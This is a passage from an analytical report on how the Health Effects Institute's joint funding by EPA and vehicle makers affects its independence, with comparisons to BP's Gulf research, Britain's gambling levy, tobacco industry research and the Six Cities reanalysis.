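The energy contracts, which pay for research on what people living near oil and gas wells may breathe or drink, make a bigger difference. If they are counted, EPA supplied more than half of the three lines in both years, and its total payments to HEI rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million. But core grants, which HEI can use across its main research programme, fell from 64 per cent of EPA's payments to 30 per cent, and the rest could go only to energy research. A funder can narrow a body's research agenda in this way without reducing its total support, though in this case there is a simpler explanation for the fall in core money.

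### A grant running out

EPA's previous core grant to HEI was for $25 million and ended on 31 March 2025, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The accounting year to June 2025 therefore included only nine months of it. HEI had also spent much of the money early. ProcurementExpress, which republishes federal audit data, lists HEI's spending from EPA research grants as $5.74 million in the year to June 2022 (*Audit 36043*, 2022), $6.00 million in the next audit (*Audit 299150*, 2024) and $4.30 million in the one after that (*Audit 329329*, 2024). It lists $1.90 million for the year to June 2025 (*Audit 379806*, 2026), a little below the $2.22 million in HEI's own report.

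These four years add up to almost $18 million. If all of it came from the $25 million grant, that leaves about $7 million for the first 15 months, which is close to the rate of the next two years. HEI spent more than $5 million a year at the start and had little left at the end. So the timing of the grant can explain the fall from 45 to 30 per cent without any decision by EPA to punish the institute or deprive it of money.

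HEI's income has previously fallen towards the end of a grant. ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, shows that total revenue fell from $13.1 million in the year to June 2011 to $9.6 million in the year to June 2015, when the institute's debts exceeded its assets by about $300,000. Revenue fell to $9.6 million again in the year to June 2020, from $12.5 million the year before, and then recovered. These totals include every funder, so EPA may not have caused all of the changes.

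Timing cannot explain the size of the next grant, though. EPA had awarded HEI the same amount three times in a row:

| Period | EPA core award |
|---|---|
| Five years from about 2010 | $25 million |
| 2015–2020 | $25 million |
| April 2020 to March 2025 | $25 million |
| September 2025 to August 2030 | $15 million |

The earliest of these figures comes from EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011), and the next from EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*. The $15 million figure comes from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award records, rather than from an EPA announcement. The $15 million award is a 40 per cent cut, and inflation had already reduced the value of the earlier awards.

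If industry kept paying $5.25 million a year, EPA would supply 49 per cent of the core money at its old average of $5 million a year, and 36 per cent at its new average of $3 million. EPA's 30 per cent share in 2025 was probably a temporary low, but the shares will not return to half and half unless EPA contributes more or industry contributes less.

If EPA cut its contribution, industry might well pay less too. Joint funding doubles the research that each side gets for its money, but it also doubles the loss when one side matches the other's cut. If the companies insisted on matching EPA exactly, and the agency cut $2 million a year, industry would cut about $2.25 million. The core budget would fall from about $10 million to $6 million. Either funder of a jointly funded body can therefore have more power over the total than its own share suggests.

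EPA could also use this power more easily than the companies could. HEI's annual report for 2025 lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. If they shared the $5.25 million equally, each would pay about $280,000, and HEI could survive the loss of any one of them. EPA's leaders can withdraw its whole contribution with one decision, whereas the companies would first have to agree among themselves.

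In June 2025, HEI's reserves without donor restrictions were $2.09 million, about seven weeks' spending. The old EPA grant ended five months before the new one began, and at the old rate EPA would have paid $2.08 million in that time, nearly the whole reserve. HEI stayed open through the gap because it had other income and could delay new studies. But if a funder delayed a renewal by another five months, it could seriously harm HEI without refusing to pay.

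The way HEI receives its money adds to this risk, because a body that pays its researchers before collecting from its funders depends on the funders' goodwill even for finished work. In June 2024, HEI had spent $6.4 million on grants for which it had not yet billed the funders, an amount equal to nearly half of its total assets. A year later, the figure was zero.

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Draft Strategic Plan 2025-2030* (2024) describes its efforts to find more sponsors and funders. Philanthropists, UNICEF and the World Bank now help fund HEI's global work, but this has so far done little to reduce its dependence on EPA and industry. Excluding industry contributions, non-federal grants and contracts fell from $870,000 to $480,000 in the year to June 2025, when they made up less than 4 per cent of revenue. Such money also tends to be for particular projects, so it would not easily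 replace a core grant.

### When the government changes its mind

Joint funding by industry and a regulator relies on the two wanting different things. The regulator also has positions to defend, so it is not neutral. In 2000, for example, HEI published a reanalysis of two studies that EPA had used to justify its 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some lawmakers had questioned the studies, but the reanalysis confirmed the findings, which supported EPA's position.

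In February 2024 the Health Effects Institute published a notice titled "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard to improve public health". The evidence may well have been robust, but the institute does not take positions on policy, and the title came close to taking the side of the EPA, its largest funder.

Since 2025 EPA's aims have moved closer to those of the industries it regulates. EPA (2025) listed protecting American auto jobs and restoring "American energy dominance" among the five pillars of its 2026 budget proposal, alongside clean air, land and water. The agency planned to reconsider rules on power plants, the oil and gas industry, and air quality in general. The proposal would have cut the agency's budget by 54 per cent, though Congress has the final decision. It would also have ended the grants for reducing diesel emissions, which had paid for the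 school bus rebates in Adar's study.

EPA has also reduced its own work on the subject. *RFK Jr. Wants More Air Pollution Research* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the agency closed the country's leading laboratory for studying how air pollution affects people. News came in January 2026 that EPA would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). That change would make research on how many people a pollutant harms less useful to the agency.

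HEI's new award reflects some of these changes. HigherGov lists clean air, auto jobs and energy dominance among the award's goals. The money comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules on vehicle emissions and air quality, while earlier grants came from the agency's research office. The move has an innocent reason, because EPA announced in July 2025 that it was closing the research office. But the officials who pay for the research now work in the office whose rules it evaluates.

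Under the terms of the grant, HEI keeps its usual procedure for choosing studies. It expects to issue one call for research a year and to fund 20 to 40 studies in all. EPA appears to have committed the full $15 million at the start, which is much better for HEI than yearly instalments. However, federal rules can allow an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its priorities.

A jointly funded body's agenda is protected by its funders' opposing interests, and it loses that protection if both want weaker rules. Each might then be content for the institute to study questions that don't threaten that goal. GAO found in 1986 that officials on both sides trusted HEI's work, but the same finding would be weaker evidence of independence today.

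So far there is no sign that EPA has interfered. In February 2025 HEI published a study by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, an awkward result for an agency that wants to relax its rules. But HEI commissioned the study years earlier, under different leadership at EPA, so it reveals little about what HEI would fund now.

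Calls for new research would show a change sooner. The two most recent, for work starting in 2026, are for studies of the reliability of satellite air quality measurements and for an award to a promising young researcher. Neither is for research on whether a particular regulation saves lives. But there are good scientific reasons to improve satellite data, and two calls are far too few to suggest a trend. HEI also had studies of truck rules and other policies under way at the end of 2025. A better test will be whether it commissions more such studies before the grant ends in 2030.

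### Taking the decision away from the payer

A funder could not withdraw if it had no choice about paying. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, but two other methods take the money from the industry and still limit its choice about paying. A company can sign a contract that commits it to paying for many years, or the law can impose a levy that every firm in the industry must pay.

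In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, with the oil still flowing, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects, which became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. BP gave some early grants directly to institutions around the Gulf. In 2011 it signed a contract with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five US Gulf states. Under the contract, a board of 20 scientists, half appointed by BP and half by the Alliance, decided what to fund.

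BP gave up the power to cut off the initiative's funding partway through if it disliked a paper. It also gave up sole control over who received grants, and researchers did not need its permission to publish. The initiative had an average of $50 million a year, roughly ten times what EPA was giving HEI for its core programme.

BP kept some influence through its half of the board, and the agreement it signed also set the research subjects: where the oil went, how it broke down, how it affected wildlife and people's health, and how to respond better to the next spill. The agreement did not include why the well had failed or whether companies should drill in such deep water. These omissions are not clear evidence of agenda bias, because the chosen subjects were important and official inquiries examined the causes of the accident. But a later scientific committee could not easily have added a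 question that the agreement left out. BP also had an unusually large stake in the findings because it was defending itself in court over the same spill for much of the period.

A single large gift can protect a research body's independence very well, but only while the money lasts. BP had promised a fixed sum and had no duty to continue, so when the initiative ended in 2020, researchers who wanted to keep studying the Gulf had to find other funders.

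Britain's gambling levy has no end date. It replaced a system in which a gambling company's licence required it to give something each year to approved organisations for research, prevention and treatment, but set no minimum, and some companies gave token amounts. Companies could also choose which approved organisation to support. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and treatment. Its staff, however honest, knew that donors could give less the following year, and some academics refused money that came from the industry this way.

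The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025 replaced these donations from April of that year. Companies now pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, roughly what customers stake minus what they win back. The rate is 1.1 per cent for most online gambling, 0.5 per cent for casinos and betting shops, and as low as 0.1 per cent for some smaller sectors. An online company that keeps £100 million of its customers' stakes therefore owes £1.1 million, regardless of its opinion of the latest research.

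The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half is for treatment, 30 per cent for prevention and 20 per cent for research. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science in Britain, runs the research programme. The companies no longer decide how much they give, who receives it or how it is split between research and treatment. Without a set split, a donor that would rather not learn about a product's harms could give generously to treatment and nothing to research.

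Ministers now have the discretion that the companies lost. They can change the levy's rates or the share that goes to research, and companies can lobby them to do so. The government also has a financial interest in gambling because it collects taxes on it. Research funding still depends on the industry's success, so it will fall if people gamble less, perhaps because the research has helped. The companies still hold the detailed records of who bets and how much, and the levy does not oblige them to share these. The system is only in its second year, so it is too early to say whether public control of the money has changed which questions researchers study.

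American accounting has a longer record of a similar problem. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that US companies follow when they report their profits. Until 2002, it relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and from the companies that had to follow its rules. A company that disliked a proposed rule could stop contributing.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a compulsory accounting support fee. Publicly traded companies pay it in proportion to their market value. Large companies pay the most but gain no more influence, because no company can withhold its share or add to it. This arrangement is a clear improvement on donations and has lasted for more than two decades.

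The fee has not freed the board from outside pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, reviews the board's budget every year before the fee can be collected. Companies can also complain to Congress. During the financial crisis, banks objected to a rule that made them value certain assets at the low market prices of the time. They could not cut the board's funding, but they persuaded members of Congress, which could change the board's powers. At a hearing in March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the board's chairman to change the guidance quickly or see Congress do it. The board issued new guidance within about four weeks.

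## Who appoints the board and chooses the studies

A sponsor can commit to steady funding and still have a say in how it is spent. BP could not cut off the Gulf research once it had signed the contract, but it appointed half of the board that awarded the grants. HEI's sponsors do not appoint its board members, but each new member needs their approval.

### The board and the committees

EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors must both accept each HEI director, and no director may currently work for a sponsor. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) summarises a talk about HEI's first board by Terry Keating, an EPA scientist who has studied the institute. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the board, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were members.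 They had reputations to lose and did not depend on HEI for a living.

Letting two opponents each veto directors can produce a more balanced board than letting only one do so. Suppose that 100 people are qualified to be directors, ranked from the most sceptical that exhaust does harm to the most alarmed about it. If only the carmakers had a veto and they rejected the 30 most alarmed, the remaining 70 would lean towards scepticism. If EPA also had a veto and rejected the 30 most sceptical, 40 people in the middle would remain.

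The shared veto stops the board from leaning toward one sponsor, but it also excludes the people most likely to press awkward questions. It offers no protection if the two sponsors come to agree, since both would then reject the same 30 people.

The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without consulting the sponsors. In 2012 Greenbaum told Congress that committee members could not be employees of sponsors and could not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. Under the Health Effects Institute's current plan, which is stricter, members should have no perceived point of view. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a toxicologist who had concluded after twenty years of research that diesel exhaust does or does not cause cancer. The board must decide how literally to take the rule, so the sponsors' say in choosing directors also indirectly affects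 the committees.

### From the sponsors' needs to a list of studies

According to Keating, the research committee and staff begin the research cycle by asking the sponsors what research they need. For the 2025–2030 plan, consulting sponsors and others took more than a year. The research committee then sets the priorities and works with the staff to draft a call for applications. Sponsors can comment on the draft but have no formal role after that.

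HEI sends the call to scientists generally and holds an online briefing for potential applicants. Outside experts score the applications. The committee then compares the top-ranked ones on scientific merit, fit with the call, and what they would add to the programme as a whole, so the highest score does not guarantee a grant. The board approves both how the committee evaluated the applications and which studies it picked. Greenbaum also considered it essential that scientists do not judge applications from their own institutions.

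The staff and committee then negotiate a contract with each successful team. According to Keating, this lets HEI shape the scope of the work and bring separate teams together.

| Step | Who decides | What sponsors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors must agree | Block a candidate |
| Appointing the committees | The board | Nothing |
| Setting five-year priorities | The research committee | Say what they need, suggest topics |
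| Writing a call for applications | The research committee and staff | Suggest ideas, comment on the draft |
| Scoring applications | Outside experts | Nothing |
| Choosing studies | The research committee recommends, the board approves | Nothing |
| Overseeing studies | The research committee and staff | Nothing formal |
| Reviewing results | The review committee | Nothing |

Sponsors can also meet the researchers at HEI's annual conference, which the institute organises partly for that purpose. Informal remarks from sponsors are hard to regulate, and most are probably harmless or useful.

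Some projects do not go through this process. Congress, EPA and industry have all asked HEI to reanalyse an important study or review the research on a subject. A sponsor can therefore start a project by requesting it, if HEI agrees. The board appoints a special panel for this work under the same independence rules, so the sponsor cannot choose the scientists.

### Two reviews that wanted HEI closer to its sponsors

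Congress asked the US General Accounting Office (GAO) whether HEI's structure and internal controls were adequate, and GAO examined the institute in 1986. GAO's summary of its findings contains no separate verdict on them. HEI had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed only four, so GAO had little finished research with which to test the institute's rules.

The National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI again in 1993. According to Keating, it found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The Academy recommended that HEI diversify its research, write a strategic plan, improve relations with its sponsors and look for new ones outside the car industry. It also suggested that HEI be less strict about keeping its funding balanced. HEI then enlarged its board, found more sponsors, and began to study pollution from sources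 other than vehicles and to reanalyse other people's data.

These complaints are fairly good evidence that the early firewall worked, because sponsors who controlled the agenda would have made sure the research was relevant to them. But GAO and the Academy responded by recommending closer contact with the sponsors. The five-year plan, now the sponsors' main chance to influence the agenda, resulted partly from that advice.

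Scholars have generally approved of this closeness. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise American regulators and found that blurring the line between science and politics can produce better policy than trying to keep them strictly apart. Keating published a longer study of HEI's recent history in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 2001. At the workshop, HEI was used as an example of a "boundary organization", a body that answers to both scientists and policymakers and stays stable because it needs the support of both.

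Guston and colleagues judge such a body by whether the parties it answers to are satisfied. That is a reasonable test of whether HEI will survive, but a poor test of its agenda, because those parties do not include people who live beside busy roads. These residents may want answers to questions that neither EPA nor the carmakers have asked.

Keating knows HEI well, but he is not disinterested either, because his employer, EPA, is one of its two main sponsors. He already worked for EPA when he gave the talk, and by January 2025 he was managing the agency's dealings with HEI, according to an EPA staff profile.

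### Oil and gas money

HEI has also applied its procedure in a field with different companies. Its energy programme began with fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas from rock. HEI Energy lists its sponsors as EPA, ExxonMobil, the oilfield company Halliburton, the American Petroleum Institute, Breakthrough Energy and the Hillman Foundation. The programme has its own research and review committees under HEI's usual rules.

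In 2019 the programme published a review of 25 studies of people's health near fracking sites. The reviewers could not determine whether fracking had contributed to the illnesses, because none of the studies had measured people's exposure directly and there were few studies of any one illness.

The Marcellus Shale Coalition, a trade group for Pennsylvania's gas industry, presented HEI's review as one of two "high-quality, independent analyses" that did not support the claims of "anti-energy activists". HEI's independence made the review more useful to the industry than one the industry had done itself would have been.

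*Major health survey links fracking in Pa., US to cancers, birth defects* (Hurdle, 2023) reports that the coalition was still citing the review four years later, in response to two health groups' collection of almost 2,500 papers and reports. Sandra Steingraber, the collection's lead author, accused the coalition of using an outdated study to create doubt, as the tobacco industry had done. She was talking about another 2019 review, by researchers in Pennsylvania and Colorado, but the objection also applies to HEI's, which predates, for example, a 2022 Yale study that found children who grew up within a mile of a gas well were twice as likely as others to develop the most common childhood leukaemia.

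Steingraber is also an interested party, since her collection calls for a complete ban on fracking. The Pennsylvania branch of the American Petroleum Institute complained that the collection included news reports and put quantity ahead of quality. The petroleum institute itself helps pay for HEI's energy programme.

A more serious criticism is about which questions the programme studies and when. HEI set up its first committee on the subject in 2015. When it held a public meeting in January 2018, it planned to begin funding research in the programme's second year (Health Effects Institute, *Scoping Meeting*, 2018). It made the first awards in 2022, and by April 2025 it had not published a report from any of the ten studies.

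These awards funded measurements of what people near the wells are exposed to. HEI Energy said research on illness would follow "where feasible and appropriate". One of the reports announced in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy publishes two investigators' reports* (2026) covers 97 water samples from wells, springs and streams in Pennsylvania, taken in areas where an earlier part of the study had suggested that fracking might have affected the groundwater.

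The scientific case for doing the work in this order is sound. The 2019 review had found that exposure was the weakest part of the evidence, and people at the 2018 meeting pointed out that regulators need to know which stage of drilling causes a problem before they can fix it. But a company that wanted to delay research on cancer could have made the same case.

HEI's published response to doubts about its funding is to describe its procedures. HEI Energy's *Our mission* lists joint funding, a board whose members are not affiliated with sponsors, and committees vetted for bias and conflicts of interest. According to HEI Energy, sponsors take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the research. These safeguards are a good answer to the charge that oil companies rig the results. Hurdle's article reports no evidence that they did, and a frank statement that existing studies could not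 settle the matter is what one would expect from careful reviewers.

HEI's case for independence is weaker on the choice of research questions. In its factsheet *Researching Community Exposures Associated with Unconventional Oil and Natural Gas Development* (2024), HEI Energy claimed that all its research was also "conceived" independently of sponsors. In its plan, published a year later, HEI acknowledges sponsors' suggestions and comments. HEI could still select studies independently after receiving this input, but the input is inconsistent with the factsheet's claim.

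HEI also listened to people other than its sponsors. The ten speakers at the 2018 meeting came from community groups, campaign groups, government and universities as well as industry. Participants asked HEI to consider noise, a growing worry for people near large drilling sites, and the awards in 2022 included research on it. Local people also wanted to know, without undue delay, whether it was all right to live near a well, but HEI's programme had not produced an answer more than eight years later.

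### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954 American tobacco companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health, and promised an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry. The body they set up, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, had such a board. Its members were respected scientists who awarded grants to researchers at universities and hospitals.

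From the 1960s the council also paid for what it called special projects, which the tobacco companies' lawyers chose and the scientific board did not review. Judge Gladys Kessler examined the arrangement in *United States v. Philip Morris*, the federal government's civil racketeering case, and ruled against the companies in 2006. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

Kessler found that the lawyers had used special projects to produce evidence and friendly witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings. She also found that lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid. Because the projects carried the council's name, they benefited from the reputation of its board, which had never reviewed them.

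The council's rules could not prevent this because they covered only ordinary grants. HEI's closest equivalent is its special panels, which also do requested work without an open competition between studies. But HEI's board appoints the scientists, and separate experts review the results. If HEI let a sponsor name a panel's members, it would have a route much like the council's.

The ordinary grants also helped the companies. Many paid for basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop, which was often good science but did little to show whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could point to this work and claim that the question was still open. But when Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists funded by the council, in a study published in 1991, more than 90 per cent agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases.

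### The German carmakers' research group

The group behind the monkey tests was called the European Research Association for Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, or EUGT from its German initials. Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded it in 2007. Bosch left in 2013, and the group closed in 2017. It had its own scientific advisory board, chaired by a well-known toxicologist.

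In 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. EUGT later commissioned a laboratory in New Mexico to compare exhaust from a modern diesel Volkswagen with exhaust from an old Ford pickup truck. In 2014 the laboratory had ten monkeys breathe diluted fumes in airtight chambers for several hours. The *New York Times*, which revealed the experiment, reported that Volkswagen had fitted the car with software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests, and that the scientists had not known this. Even a favourable result would therefore have shown little about the car's emissions on the road.

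EUGT never published the experiment. Volkswagen's chief lobbyist told the newspaper *Bild* that the researchers had first proposed using human volunteers and that he had refused to allow it. Refusing was probably kinder, but it meant that a funder's employee had made a decision about a study's design. At HEI, the research committee would make that decision.

In another EUGT project, researchers at the university hospital in Aachen had 25 healthy people breathe nitrogen dioxide, a gas found in diesel exhaust, for three hours. This project had more of the usual safeguards, since an ethics committee approved the work and the researchers published it. But a single short exposure in healthy adults can show very little about years of exposure in children with asthma. A company hoping for reassuring results would not have needed to interfere with the study once it had agreed to the question.

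The Council for Tobacco Research had a scientific board with real power over grants, but the companies bypassed it. At EUGT, the scientists could advise, but the carmakers ran the group and supplied all the money, so no funder had an opposing interest. EUGT also had no firm duty to publish. A regulator paying half the cost might have asked why anyone needed the monkey experiment, and the carmakers would have found it hard to keep the regulator quiet about the result.

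### How advice can narrow an agenda

HEI's sponsors have no vote on studies, but they can influence which ones are chosen by commenting on a call for applications. Suppose the research committee drafts a call for studies of "traffic pollution and the brain". A sponsor replies that the evidence on dementia is too thin and that a call about strokes would give clearer answers. If the committee agrees, a team with an excellent proposal on dementia will score badly for relevance or not apply at all. The outside experts, the committee and the board will all have followed the rules without rejecting a dementia study on its merits.

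The sponsor may also have been right. Carmakers know things that academics don't, such as which engines they will be selling in five years.

The timing of the plan gives the sponsors' advice extra weight. The Health Effects Institute says the plan "serves as the basis for" the sponsors' five-year renewals, so the research committee sets its priorities just as the sponsors' existing commitments are about to expire. Greenbaum described the plan in his 2022 workshop slides as a way to answer key questions for sponsors and others.

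HEI acknowledges in its current plan that "sponsor concerns" are one reason it has broadened its work over the years. This influence is mostly benign because it adds subjects. HEI announces new programmes, but outsiders seldom learn of a topic that the committee dropped after a sponsor objected.

One way to test for narrowing is to look for studies that a sponsor had good reason to prevent. HEI paid for three studies of whether low levels of air pollution, including levels below current legal limits, harm people. The studies covered 68 million people in the United States, 8 million in Canada and 25 million in Europe. A finding of harm would strengthen the case for tighter limits, which could cost vehicle makers money. The studies found links between low levels of pollution and ill health.

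Eight of the 48 studies that HEI started between April 2020 and March 2025 examined whether particular clean-air measures had worked. Their findings could be unwelcome to a carmaker if a costly rule had saved lives, or to EPA if it hadn't.

This is decent evidence that the carmakers cannot keep a subject off the agenda by themselves. But EPA had a strong interest in the research on low exposures because it sets the limits, so the studies had the support of one powerful sponsor. A harder test would be a study that neither sponsor wanted, and the Volkswagen scandal suggests what its subject might be. EPA had certified cars whose emissions on the road were far above the limit, and evidence of the problem came from researchers working for an environmental group. Checking whether cars comply with the rules was outside HEI's usual work on health, so its absence from the agenda doesn't prove bias,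 but it does show that a regulator and an industry can both fail to examine the same problem.

Conflicts of interest can arise even when a public agency chooses the studies. In the early 2000s the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, gave money to an institute at NIH for research on how chemicals affect health, and had a similar arrangement with EPA. The council's members made the kinds of products the scientists would study. GAO's *Federal Research* (2005) examined concerns that the council could influence the research, and urged both agencies to review such arrangements more carefully for conflicts of interest.

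### The Cohen criteria

In response to the tobacco industry's record, Joanna Cohen and colleagues published eight criteria in *Tobacco Control* in 2009 for judging whether a research programme funded by tobacco money would be acceptable. HEI has nothing to do with tobacco, but most of the criteria would suit any industry. The table applies them to HEI's published rules.

| Criterion | How HEI does |
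|---|---|
| Transparency and independence | Mostly meets it: HEI names its sponsors and keeps them out of selection |
| Competitive funding process | Meets it for ordinary studies, through open calls and outside scoring |
| Ownership of data and freedom to publish | Meets it on freedom to publish: researchers may also publish in journals |
| Independent research agenda | Partly meets it: the committee decides, but sponsors advise and then decide on renewal |
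| Governance | Partly meets it: directors are not sponsors' employees, but sponsors can block them |
| Protection against conflicts of interest | Mostly meets it, with some discretion over past funding and opinions |
| Counterbalance to the industry's public relations gains | Doubtful |
| Feasibility | Meets it: HEI has operated since 1980 |

The public relations criterion reflects the fact that a company can benefit from paying for research whatever the research finds. HEI takes no policy positions, but its sponsors and others who quote its work can. When the gas industry used the 2019 review to argue against evidence of harm, the main check on that argument was the review's own account of what the studies could not show. People who read only the trade group's version would not have seen all of that account.

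HEI does well on most of the eight criteria, but counting how many a body meets would be a mistake. The Council for Tobacco Research could have claimed to meet several with its ordinary grants. Outside scientists awarded them, no tobacco employee sat on the scientific board, and the researchers generally published what they found. The council was also feasible, since it lasted more than forty years. But its agenda was not independent, and that was enough to make its other strengths useful to the tobacco companies.

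## Who controls the data, the review and publication

Results need protection even when funders have no say in which studies are done. When a study ends, a sponsor may want to see the paper early, ask for more analysis or keep the data private. Researchers also have their own reasons to play down a dull or embarrassing result. The second half of HEI's procedure deals with these risks.

### From final report to publication at HEI

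After finishing an HEI study, a team presents its results to the research committee in a webinar and then writes a final report. The researchers may also publish in journals, but Greenbaum says the report must cover every analysis they performed. If a team looks for links between traffic fumes and ten diseases and finds only one, it must also report the nine results that showed no link. The main drawback for researchers is the time they spend writing up work that no journal wants.

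HEI then passes the report to its review committee. The research committee would be a poor reviewer because it recommended the study and supervised it for years, so a bad report would reflect on its own judgement. The review committee can demand revisions, and HEI publishes only after the committee has approved the revised version. The board then checks that everyone followed the procedure. The drawback is that HEI has to find two sets of experts without conflicts of interest, in a field where many people have worked together.

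Outside auditors for the Health Effects Institute (HEI) check a study halfway through and again at the end. They can tell whether the data were copied correctly, which reviewers who read only the report cannot. Studies that have no human subjects and are unlikely to be used in regulation get an audit only if HEI decides they need one. This saves money but makes errors in laboratory studies more likely to go unnoticed.

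The review committee also writes the critical commentary that accompanies each report. The commentary interprets the findings and compares them with other research, so the researchers' interpretation is not the only one readers see. HEI Energy adds a summary for people who aren't scientists.

This process is slow. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) said it expected to publish 26 reports outside its energy programme in the five years to March 2025, or about five a year, and to have 12 more in review. At that rate, clearing the queue would take a little over two years, which is a rough guide to how long a report waits. The delay benefits a sponsor who dislikes a finding, even if the sponsor did nothing to cause it. Journal articles reduce the problem, since 19 of the reports had led to 140 articles. HEI also has to pay auditors, editors and the staff who pass comments between reviewers and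 researchers, which leaves less money for new studies.

HEI requires researchers to share their data as far as confidentiality allows, so someone who doubts a result can test it instead of arguing about who paid for it. However, medical records are hard to share, and HEI reports only that some of the data from its three studies of low pollution levels are public.

The ban on policy positions protects the credibility of later studies. Greenbaum explained that if HEI had called for tighter limits on diesel exhaust, people could dismiss its next finding of harm as support for a position it had already taken. The ban requires almost no resources, but it leaves others, including the sponsors, to argue over what to do about a finding.

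When HEI published its plan in April 2025, two of its newer programmes did not yet have review committees, one working mainly in Asia and Africa (Global Initiatives) and one studying pollution in American communities. HEI explained that both had only recently begun to fund independent research, and it promised them the same review procedure once studies were complete. This is reasonable, but appointing the reviewers before anyone has seen results would be safer, because a board that appoints them later may know which findings they will judge.

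### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's rules faced a harder test over two studies that other researchers had already published. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities, followed for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 552,138 adults in an American Cancer Society study. The likely cause in both was fine particles, specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

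EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles relied on studies by Harvard and the American Cancer Society. Industry faced the cost of meeting the limits, and critics suspected that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. They also pointed out that the pollution measurements covered only a few years of people's lives. Some critics insisted that data from federally funded research should be public. EPA needed its evidence to withstand the dispute, so it joined industry and members of Congress in urging Harvard and the Cancer Society to let others examine the data.

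But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, which publishing the data might have broken. Refusing to share the data made them look as if they had something to hide. In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at Harvard's School of Public Health, asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the data. The Cancer Society later did the same. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes what followed.

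HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work, under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. It excluded anyone who had worked on either study. It considered what candidates had said publicly about the new limits, and how they had said it, but did not automatically exclude anyone for having spoken. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. Upton's panel checked whether the best of them had done research meant to support one side of the dispute, worked closely with the original authors, or helped write EPA's own review of the science. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

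Krewski's team received the data, but the critics did not. An agreement signed in March 1998 required the team to work in a secure computing facility and to return or destroy its copies of the data when it finished. Harvard and the Cancer Society still owned the original data, and nobody could share the data without the original researchers' written consent. Those researchers answered technical questions and could comment on the results but took no part in the new calculations.

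The team also had to set out its plan in advance. An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and campaign groups commented on the draft, and HEI presented it for public comment in April 1998. Anyone could then compare the report with the plan for signs that the team had tried dozens of calculations and reported only the most striking.

The work began with an audit and a recalculation. The auditors found a few mistakes in how the original researchers had coded or included people, but correcting them made no material difference. The table compares the original and recalculated risks of death in the most polluted city, relative to the least polluted.

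| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in fine particles between the two cities (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original relative risk | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Recalculated relative risk | 1.28 | 1.18 |

Both risks rose slightly, which was the opposite of what the critics had hoped for.

Reproducing a result with the same data and method shows only that the original researchers calculated it correctly. The second part of the work tested whether other reasonable methods would give a different answer. Krewski's team added factors the published analyses had left out, such as exercise and marital status, and the results barely changed. The auditors could not check the Cancer Society study's air measurements, so the team built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

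Some tests did weaken the link. In the Six Cities data, it fell substantially but remained statistically significant once the team accounted for the general decline in pollution during the study. In the Cancer Society data, it shrank when the team allowed for neighbouring cities tending to have similar air and similar death rates, and also when they added sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that was itself associated with deaths. HEI's reviewers warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have gone too far, because fine particles spread over whole regions. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

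The reanalysis therefore supported EPA's case that dirty air was associated with earlier deaths, but gave less support to its case that fine particles were the specific cause. A reanalysis designed to please EPA would probably have put less emphasis on sulphur dioxide.

The work took more than three years, from Ware's letter to publication in July 2000. That was too late for the 1997 decision, but HEI had timed it for EPA's next review of the limits. In 1998, partly because of this dispute, Congress passed a law to give the public access to data from federally funded research.

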